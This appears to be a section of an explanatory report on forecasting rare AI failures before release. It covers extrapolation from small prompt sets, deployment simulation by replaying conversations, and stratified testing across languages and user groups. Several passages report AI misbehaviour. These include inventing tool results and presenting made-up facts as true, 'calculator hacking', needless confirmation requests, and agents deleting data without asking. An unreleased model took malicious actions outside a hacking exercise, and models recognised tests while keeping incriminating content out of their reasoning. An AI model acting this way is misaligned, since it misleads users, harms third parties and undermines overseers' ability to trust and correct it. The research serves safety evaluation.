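Anthropic checked the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. A version of Claude that rarely refuses requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers then directly calculated the probability that each prompt would make a model produce one fixed harmful sentence, without sampling thousands of answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, then compared each forecast with the actual value.

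When 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores among the test prompts, while a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores. The line gave too low a forecast in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

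The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, even though 72% were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large errors probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average error in the probability itself was below 2 percentage points.

A fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They correctly predicted 75% of the cases that matter most, in which no test prompt worked more than half the time but a later one did.

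The team also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might give a sales or medical assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer would give it more power or help it avoid a shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in real work.

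None of these forecasts covered more than 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as in any of the experiments, although Anthropic argues that forecasting for billions "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. Anthropic's summary of the research compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements near the surface would not reveal it.

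### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

Chance usually makes the forecast too high, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). When rarity is averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest-scoring prompt in a test of 1,000 is rarer than the 1 in 1,000 the method assumes, so the forecast scores rise too quickly. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this bias as favourable to safety. The bias also fits Anthropic's finding that only about a third of forecasts were too low.

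But the forecast can be far too low if real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test does not, because the ten highest scores then come only from familiar kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in every hundred million and makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. A better formula cannot fix this if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on the rare kind.

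If a rare kind of prompt makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, while a released system that receives a million prompts is almost certain to encounter it. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

Schwarzer and Niekum found the problem in real conversations too. They took 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts from tests of 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models at some release sizes. At each model's worst release size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier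 or harder to forecast.

This is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears. Anthropic's smallest test had 100 prompts, more than twice as many. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast results for 50,000, the forecasts for four of five measures were too high on average, including the forecast for offensive openings from the smallest Qwen3 model. They suggest that some scores approach a ceiling while the forecast line keeps rising. Small tests may therefore explain much of the forecasting error on WildChat, although a larger test would still miss any kind of prompt that was rare enough.

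### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model so that its worst failures lie on the line. They randomly split a large collection of prompts into a small set, which represents the test, and a large set, which represents use after release. They fit the line to the small set and measure how far the line is from the highest scores in the large set. They then adjust the model slightly to close the gap, and repeat the process with new splits.

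Adjusting a model to make its failures easier to predict can make them more common. In a trial with a single fixed split and no protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk, and also penalises changes to the model's other behaviour.

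They tested the method on a game in which a small model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model directly against leaks. Both methods made the worst leak far less likely.

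The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simple game in which a program crosses a grid while avoiding traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to play better cut it by a factor of 15. The method beat ordinary training only after a further correction to both sets of forecasts. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

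Training against a measure of risk can also make the measure less reliable. Because the password score is based only on the first word of a reply, a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the opening, and the trained model never leaked it. A developer using the method would need similar checks that were not used in training.

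The remedy still requires large tests, because training involves scoring about as many prompts as the forecasts will cover. It would save work mainly for a developer who trains a model once and then makes many forecasts for it from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum have trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots.

### Making harmful answers common enough to count

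Forecasting reduces the number of prompts a tester needs, but the tester still has to measure each prompt's elicitation probability. In the invented example, the prompt with the tenth-highest probability produces a failure about once in 97 million answers, which is too rare to measure by collecting answers and waiting for a failure.

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for such cases. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration by counting each harmful answer as only a fraction of a failure. Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 100,000 tries, and the copy does so once in ten. A thousand answers from the copy will include about 100 harmful ones. If each harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth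 of a failure. The 100 harmful answers then count as 0.01 failures in 1,000 tries, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate less precise. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have about a 5% chance of including at least one failure.

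Their method gives a practical estimate of the chance of any harmful answer, whereas Anthropic's experiments mostly estimated the chance of one fixed sentence. But it requires an automated judge that reliably identifies harm and access to the model's weights, which most outside testers do not have. It also involves producing harmful output on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe, as OpenAI found when a test of hacking ability reached Hugging Face's systems.

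Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much wording matters. They had another model rewrite each of 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. A tester who tries each question in only one wording may therefore miss most of the risk.

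They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than forecasting for a release. The second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and because they divided the rewordings at random, both groups probably included versions of most questions.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies a related idea from the physical sciences for simulating events too rare to wait for. The paper reports using 8 million generated texts to study outputs that would normally occur about once in a hundred trillion. Ordinary sampling would need over 12 million times as many texts to see one such output on average. But according to Angell and colleagues, the experiments mainly measured how readable the text was, using a model trained on simple stories. They are evidence that the method can produce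 very rare outputs, but not that a developer could use it to find rare dangerous behaviour in a large chatbot.

### How much testing a forecast saves

Anthropic's results suggest that forecast accuracy depends more on the size of the test than on the size of the release. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.29 orders of magnitude for 10,000 prompts and 1.43 for 80,000. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

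If the line really is straight, the number of test prompts can grow much more slowly than reach. Small errors in the slope matter more the further the tester extends the line. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six tenfold steps, while going to 100,000 takes two, so the error in the forecast score is roughly three times as large. The error in the slope shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so the tester could compensate by fitting the line to nine times as many high scores, which would take about 9,000 test prompts. Under the rule of three, the same increase in reach, from 100,000 to a billion, would require 10,000 times as many tests.

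The saving in computing is smaller. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took 100,000 answers, and the forecasts covered no more than 10,000 prompts. Importance sampling could reduce the number of answers, as could Anthropic's suggestion to stop sampling prompts that clearly won't be among the ten most likely to produce the failure. A forecast for a billion prompts would more easily justify that much computing, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

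Forecasts are also uncertain. When Anthropic used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole release, the average error was a factor of about 20. If forecasts of the number of failures were equally uncertain, a developer with a limit of 100 failures a year might want a forecast of five or fewer before releasing the model. A forecast of 10,000 would be a strong reason to delay the release, even if the model had passed every test.

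Forecasts may work best alongside staged release. Anthropic suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use and forecasting how much longer the system can run at low risk. A developer that made each stage ten times as large as the last could refit the line after every stage and extrapolate only tenfold at a time. Prompts from real users would also be more representative than those invented by a tester.

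### Users the test did not anticipate

All of these methods need test prompts that resemble the ones people will send. In Anthropic's experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures. The company acknowledges that real attackers may adapt to the model, and that people may find new uses for it as they discover what it can do.

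It would be hard to tell in advance whether two groups of users are similar enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the release is large enough. In the password game, drawing the test only from the mildest type of prompt and leaving the other types for later raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training the model to be predictable corrected most of this, but only because they had examples of the later prompts.

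In the earlier example, Burmese accounted for one conversation in 1,000. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including no Burmese prompts, and even if it includes one or two, the line will mostly reflect other languages. The developer could instead fit a separate line to several hundred Burmese prompts. If it did this for every group it was concerned about, the amount of testing would grow with the number of groups rather than the number of users.

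That works only for groups and harms that the developer can name. Replaying real conversations from an earlier model would add prompts that no tester had thought of, but only from people who used that model. A forecast also cannot cover a harm that nobody measures. The developer can only draw more prompts at random and hope to include the kinds of user that nobody has thought to look for. It needs twice as many prompts to have the same chance of finding a group half as common.

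## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a widely used model can test the next one on real conversations from its logs, rather than having to imagine everything people will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays such conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave, a method called deployment simulation.

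### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
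4. The developer adds any important new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions by which a grading model will recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list missed anything, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close each forecast came.

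Suppose someone sent the old model ten messages about a debt, and the sample includes the sixth message. The new model receives the first six messages and the old model's first five replies, then writes a reply to the sixth message. The replay stops there because the person's real seventh message responded to the old model's sixth reply. OpenAI simulated several further turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

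OpenAI's standard test, Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but only ones in which earlier models misbehaved. It therefore measures how well a model handles hard cases, but not how often those cases arise. Deployment simulation samples evenly from ordinary use, so the share of bad replies is a direct estimate of the failure rate.

### How the forecasts did

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations covered four releases in the GPT-5 series, and the team used each release to forecast failure rates in the next. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 involved prohibited content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The median forecast was off by a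 factor of 1.5.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These figures cover only the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on that part of the test, so it could not have shown a change. Without those three cases, the forecasts were right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When small changes are included as well, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

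Deployment simulation compared less favourably with a much simpler forecast, that each rate will stay the same as for the last model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but there was no clear evidence that it was more accurate overall (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence). It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't use this difference to choose between the forecasts, because it doesn't know before the release which rates will change. However, a forecast of no change can't warn a developer that a rate will rise.

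OpenAI publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, which guards against adjusting them to fit the results. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly beat last time's rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The new ones clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the advantage shrank (p = 0.047) after the team corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

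The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
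| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low, and the actual rate tripled when it had been forecast to fall. Using the forecast, OpenAI would have expected 17,000 cases in a billion replies instead of 352,000. All nine forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

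Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the audit in step 3 can find a new behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that the audit would have caught it before release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Both the forecasts and the "actual" rates depend on the same grading model. If the grader missed half the cases in which a model encouraged dependence, both figures would halve and the forecast would look just as accurate. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict its grader's labels, which is not quite the same as predicting harm.

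### Why some forecasts were wrong

The predictions might have been off because people used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or because the replay did not reproduce real conditions. To separate these explanations, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any gap beyond chance between the replayed and actual rates had to come from the replay conditions. The difference between GPT-5.4's replayed failure rates on the two sets of conversations showed the effect of a change in use.

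Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay conditions. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves users, and they have since corrected this.

Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The team sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now thinks the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

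### Replaying the work of agents

Conversations in which the model used tools are harder to replay faithfully. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites it used may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the harm the test is meant to predict, as happened when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. The second model could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of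 the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from a judge that could not tell them apart.

The bank Nubank makes a similar compromise when it tests customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulations in which the agents choose which tools to use, but tools that depend on stored data return synthetic responses. A batch of 100 simulated cases takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to choose which versions to try with real customers, and bases its final decision on the results of those trials. Its experience supports using simulation to screen versions, but does not test OpenAI's claim that replays can predict failure rates. No one appears to have published an independent replication of that claim, which would be difficult without a large developer's logs.

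### Use in later releases

OpenAI has since used the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations twice, once with GPT-5.5 and once with Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Comparing the two replays helps because a flaw in the simulation should affect both similarly. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much prohibited content as GPT-5.5 overall, but 40% more prohibited sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and roughly 40% fewer bad replies about mental health.

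These changes were significant at the 10% level, but the test did not correct for the number of comparisons. If a developer makes 20 such comparisons, about two will appear significant by chance alone. OpenAI also could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation too much. Without step 5, outsiders cannot know whether to trust the forecasts.

A forecast about coding agents was more accurate. In replays of employees' tasks, Sol took severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees using Sol for real work.

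OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks, in which the monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a rate of one such action in 18,000 tasks. All the tasks came from OpenAI employees, and the company warns that they are a poor direct measure of safety in public use. The card's main sections on safety and alignment give no forecast for ChatGPT conversations, although Astra was about to be released to ChatGPT's paying customers.

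Replays of routine work can also miss what a model does in unusual situations. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious actions, such as attacking the suppliers of open-source software. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how far the result applies to real systems. But an employee's ordinary coding tasks would rarely put a model in that position.

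### Whether models recognise a replay

Evaluators worry about models recognising tests, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends.

To see whether replays avoid this problem, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Traditional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

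The team also monitored the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. In traditional alignment tests, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and at a similar rate in replays.

The result for coding agents is less reassuring. When OpenAI replayed employees' tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% when a mix of models originally did the work. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one person replied that tool errors can trigger this awareness, as can other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. These also happen in real use, but an imperfect tool simulator could produce more of them.

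When OpenAI excludes every task in which either model expressed such awareness, Astra still has about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This comparison cannot exclude any tasks in which Astra recognised the test but didn't say so in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, so this check is weaker than it would have been for earlier models.

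### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could be used instead. Its million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when researchers offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote.

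Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts based on the replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent logs. The replay forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would be right in about 50%. For dishonesty and similar faults, graders normally read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. The average error on those faults was a factor of 2.5 when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

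Sheahan and Carroll report that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for six of the faults most connected with tools and long tasks than for the other faults. Two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The data also comes from ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies.

Public data lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Both methods may measure a general tendency that extends to serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may mostly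 reflect ordinary faults, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

Outsiders can make these forecasts, but only the developer can check them against real use. Anyone who uses WildChat to judge another company's model has to assume the forecast errors would be about as large as those OpenAI found for its own.

### How reach improves the test

A developer's supply of realistic test prompts grows with its number of users. If it replayed all the conversations from one day, it would have a 95% chance of including any failure that happens at least three times a day on average, however many users it had. Replay therefore lets the developer scale testing with its number of users without writing any prompts. But each replayed reply takes about as much computing as the original, and grading it takes more.

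Developers therefore replay only a sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times.

Finding rarer failures requires far larger samples. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a chatbot with a billion conversations a day would produce 100 cases daily, but a replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. A replay of 30 million would probably include at least one. But the audit might miss a single example, and in its plan for GPT-5.4, OpenAI assumed only that the audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour that appeared ten times. To have a 95% chance of ten examples, a developer would need to replay about 157 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations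 more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. This would reduce the number needed, as would the methods for forecasting rare failures from small tests.

A chatbot with a billion conversations a day could supply 157 million in under four hours, while a company with 100,000 a day would need more than four years. The difference matters less than it seems, because a failure that rare would affect the smaller company's users only about once every 100 days. A new company is at a greater disadvantage with common failures at its first release, when it has no logs to replay. It can use public conversations, but these may be nothing like the ones people have with, say, a medical assistant. Opening the product to a small group first would give the company its own conversations to replay before it admitted more people.

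### Uses missing from the logs

Even OpenAI's sample left out a good deal of use. The ChatGPT study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed the company to use their conversations to improve its models. It also excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding product, and API use. Some people probably choose temporary chats because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations may carry different risks from those in the sample.

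If the excluded uses made up 20% of all conversations and failed ten times as often as the others, the overall failure rate would be 2.8 times the rate in the sample. Replaying more of the same conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The developer would need a separate sample of each missing use, as it would for small groups of users.

Logs also reflect what the old model could do. If a new model can make payments, no earlier conversation will contain a request to pay someone. People may also have stopped asking for things the old model did badly, and may start again when a better one arrives. Williams and colleagues found that changes in use between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused fairly small prediction errors, but they caution against assuming this would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. Releasing the model to a small group of users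 first could supply the missing conversations, but the developer would need other tests to decide whether the new feature was safe enough for that group.

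## What a varied user population adds

A chatbot can gain many users without gaining new kinds of user, for example if it already serves English-speaking office workers and ten times as many of them sign up. It can also become riskier without growing, if teenagers replace some of its adult users. Safety testing therefore needs to account for the variety of users separately from their number. The main question is whether a more varied audience calls for more tests of the same kind or for different ones.

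### The cost of testing every group

Suppose a group accounts for a share w of all conversations, and a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate within that group is no higher than p. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3/p tests from the group with no failures. If it picks conversations at random, it needs about 3/(pw) in total, because only a share w of them will come from the group. If it instead tests each group separately, which is called stratified testing, it needs only 3/p tests from each group, however small the group is.

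The table uses a bound of 1 in 10,000. The last column shows how many tests each group would get if the developer ran 30,000 random tests, which is enough to bound the failure rate across all users.

| Group's share of use | Random tests needed to bound the group's rate | Stratified tests needed | Tests the group gets out of 30,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
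| 0.5% | 6 million | 30,000 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | 30 |

A developer that cares only about total harm could stop at 30,000 random tests. The group with 0.5% of use would then get about 150 tests, which, even if all clean, would be compatible with a failure rate of 2% there. That is 200 times the bound for users as a whole. HSE's limit on individual risk, which gives everyone a minimum of protection, is a precedent for giving small groups their own test quotas.

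Covering G groups takes 3G/p stratified tests, or 600,000 for 20 groups. Random sampling would take 6 million tests if the smallest group had 0.5% of use, but about 600,000 if all 20 groups were the same size. Stratifying therefore saves work only when some groups are much smaller than others.

With many groups, the 95% standard is also weaker than it looks. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of 20 is wrong could be as high as 64%. Keeping that combined chance at 5% takes about 6/p tests per group, which doubles the total to 1.2 million.

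If p stays the same, these figures don't depend on the number of users. Under the H/N rule, though, p falls as the number of users grows, so every group's quota rises.

### Who chooses the groups

Testers often choose the groups they are able to test. In a joint exercise in February 2025, government institutes that evaluate AI tested two models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes wanted a mix of languages with more and fewer resources for training AI, and had fluent speakers of all ten. The exercise did not include Spanish, Hindi, Arabic or Burmese, even though Burmese speakers are a fast-growing share of ChatGPT's users.

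Singapore's institute led the exercise and ran the tests in all ten languages. The others helped translate and judged the answers, and only Australia and Japan also ran their own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined each institute's role in this exercise and two others by the same international network, and found no joint exercise published after one in July 2025.

A developer with its own logs could find groups by looking for what the users who met failures have in common. This can reveal groups that nobody thought of, but it also produces false alarms. If the developer checks 1,000 possible groups at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look unusually risky by chance. It would have to run new tests on the flagged groups before concluding that any of them needed a permanent quota.

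Whoever lists the user groups to test also decides whose problems with the system count, so it matters whether the developer, an outside evaluator or a legislator writes the list. Developers know the most about who uses their systems, but they have some reason to leave out groups their models serve badly.

### Where groups overlap

People belong to several groups at once. Ten languages, four age bands and three states of health make 120 combinations, and running 30,000 tests for each would take 3.6 million tests in total.

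Counting each test towards several quotas reduces the number needed. A test that imitates a Korean-speaking teenager counts for both Korean speakers and teenagers, so 300,000 tests spread evenly over the combinations would provide 30,000 for every language and more than enough for each age band and state of health. But each combination would get only 2,500 tests, so a failure rate of up to 12 in 10,000 could go undetected. An intermediate option of 1.2 million tests would provide at least 30,000 for every pair of characteristics, such as Korean speakers who are also teenagers. Those tests could still miss a fault that affects only Korean-speaking teenagers with an eating disorder.

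Real groups are harder to separate than this. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, who live under different laws and write in either of two sets of characters. Canada's institute handled Cantonese in the joint exercise. It translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so. A quota for "Cantonese speakers" would not have specified which of at least two audiences to test for.

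### Tests in ten languages

For the exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open models that are now old, and reported the results without saying which model each result came from. Human reviewers judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

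On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The differences were larger for some harms. For jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, English did worse than other languages. Acceptable answers were about 8% less common in English than in the best language for one model, and 14% less common for the other. A developer that tested only in English would have overestimated how well the models handled jailbreaks in other languages and underestimated how well they handled privacy.

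The Cantonese results suggest that even equal failure rates can be misleading. Bad answers were about as common in Cantonese as in English, but some prompts that got good answers in English got bad ones in Cantonese, and vice versa. Testing only in English would have given the developer about the right failure rate but an incomplete list of failures to repair. Canada's institute used only a subset of the prompts, with no jailbreaks, so the model might have done worse in Cantonese on a full test.

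Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested each language in a single run, with 100 prompts per language in most categories. An acceptance rate of 85% measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could explain many of the smaller gaps.

The exercise also showed why testing in a new language takes more than translation. The institutes had another LLM judge the same answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the LLM accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

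Errors on this scale make it impossible to measure rare failures with an automated judge alone. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, 30,000 tests should contain about three failures. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would add about 300 false alarms, and fluent speakers would have to read every flagged answer to find the three real failures. If the judge also missed failures, they would have to read answers it had passed too. A developer can buy more computing power to run more tests, but meeting a quota of tests in Telugu also requires enough people who can read Telugu and recognise a dangerous answer.

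Some answers were too confused to judge. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, one model produced a muddle of Telugu and English that included a biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. A model this weak in a language may pass many safety tests because it can't give dangerous instructions in that language. The next model might be fluent enough to give them, so a passing result in a poorly supported language could go out of date sooner than one in English.

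### What people do with a good model

Testers can cover different languages fairly easily by translating prompts, but they have a harder time reproducing how people decide what to ask, what to leave out and which parts of an answer to believe.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses.

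When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot.

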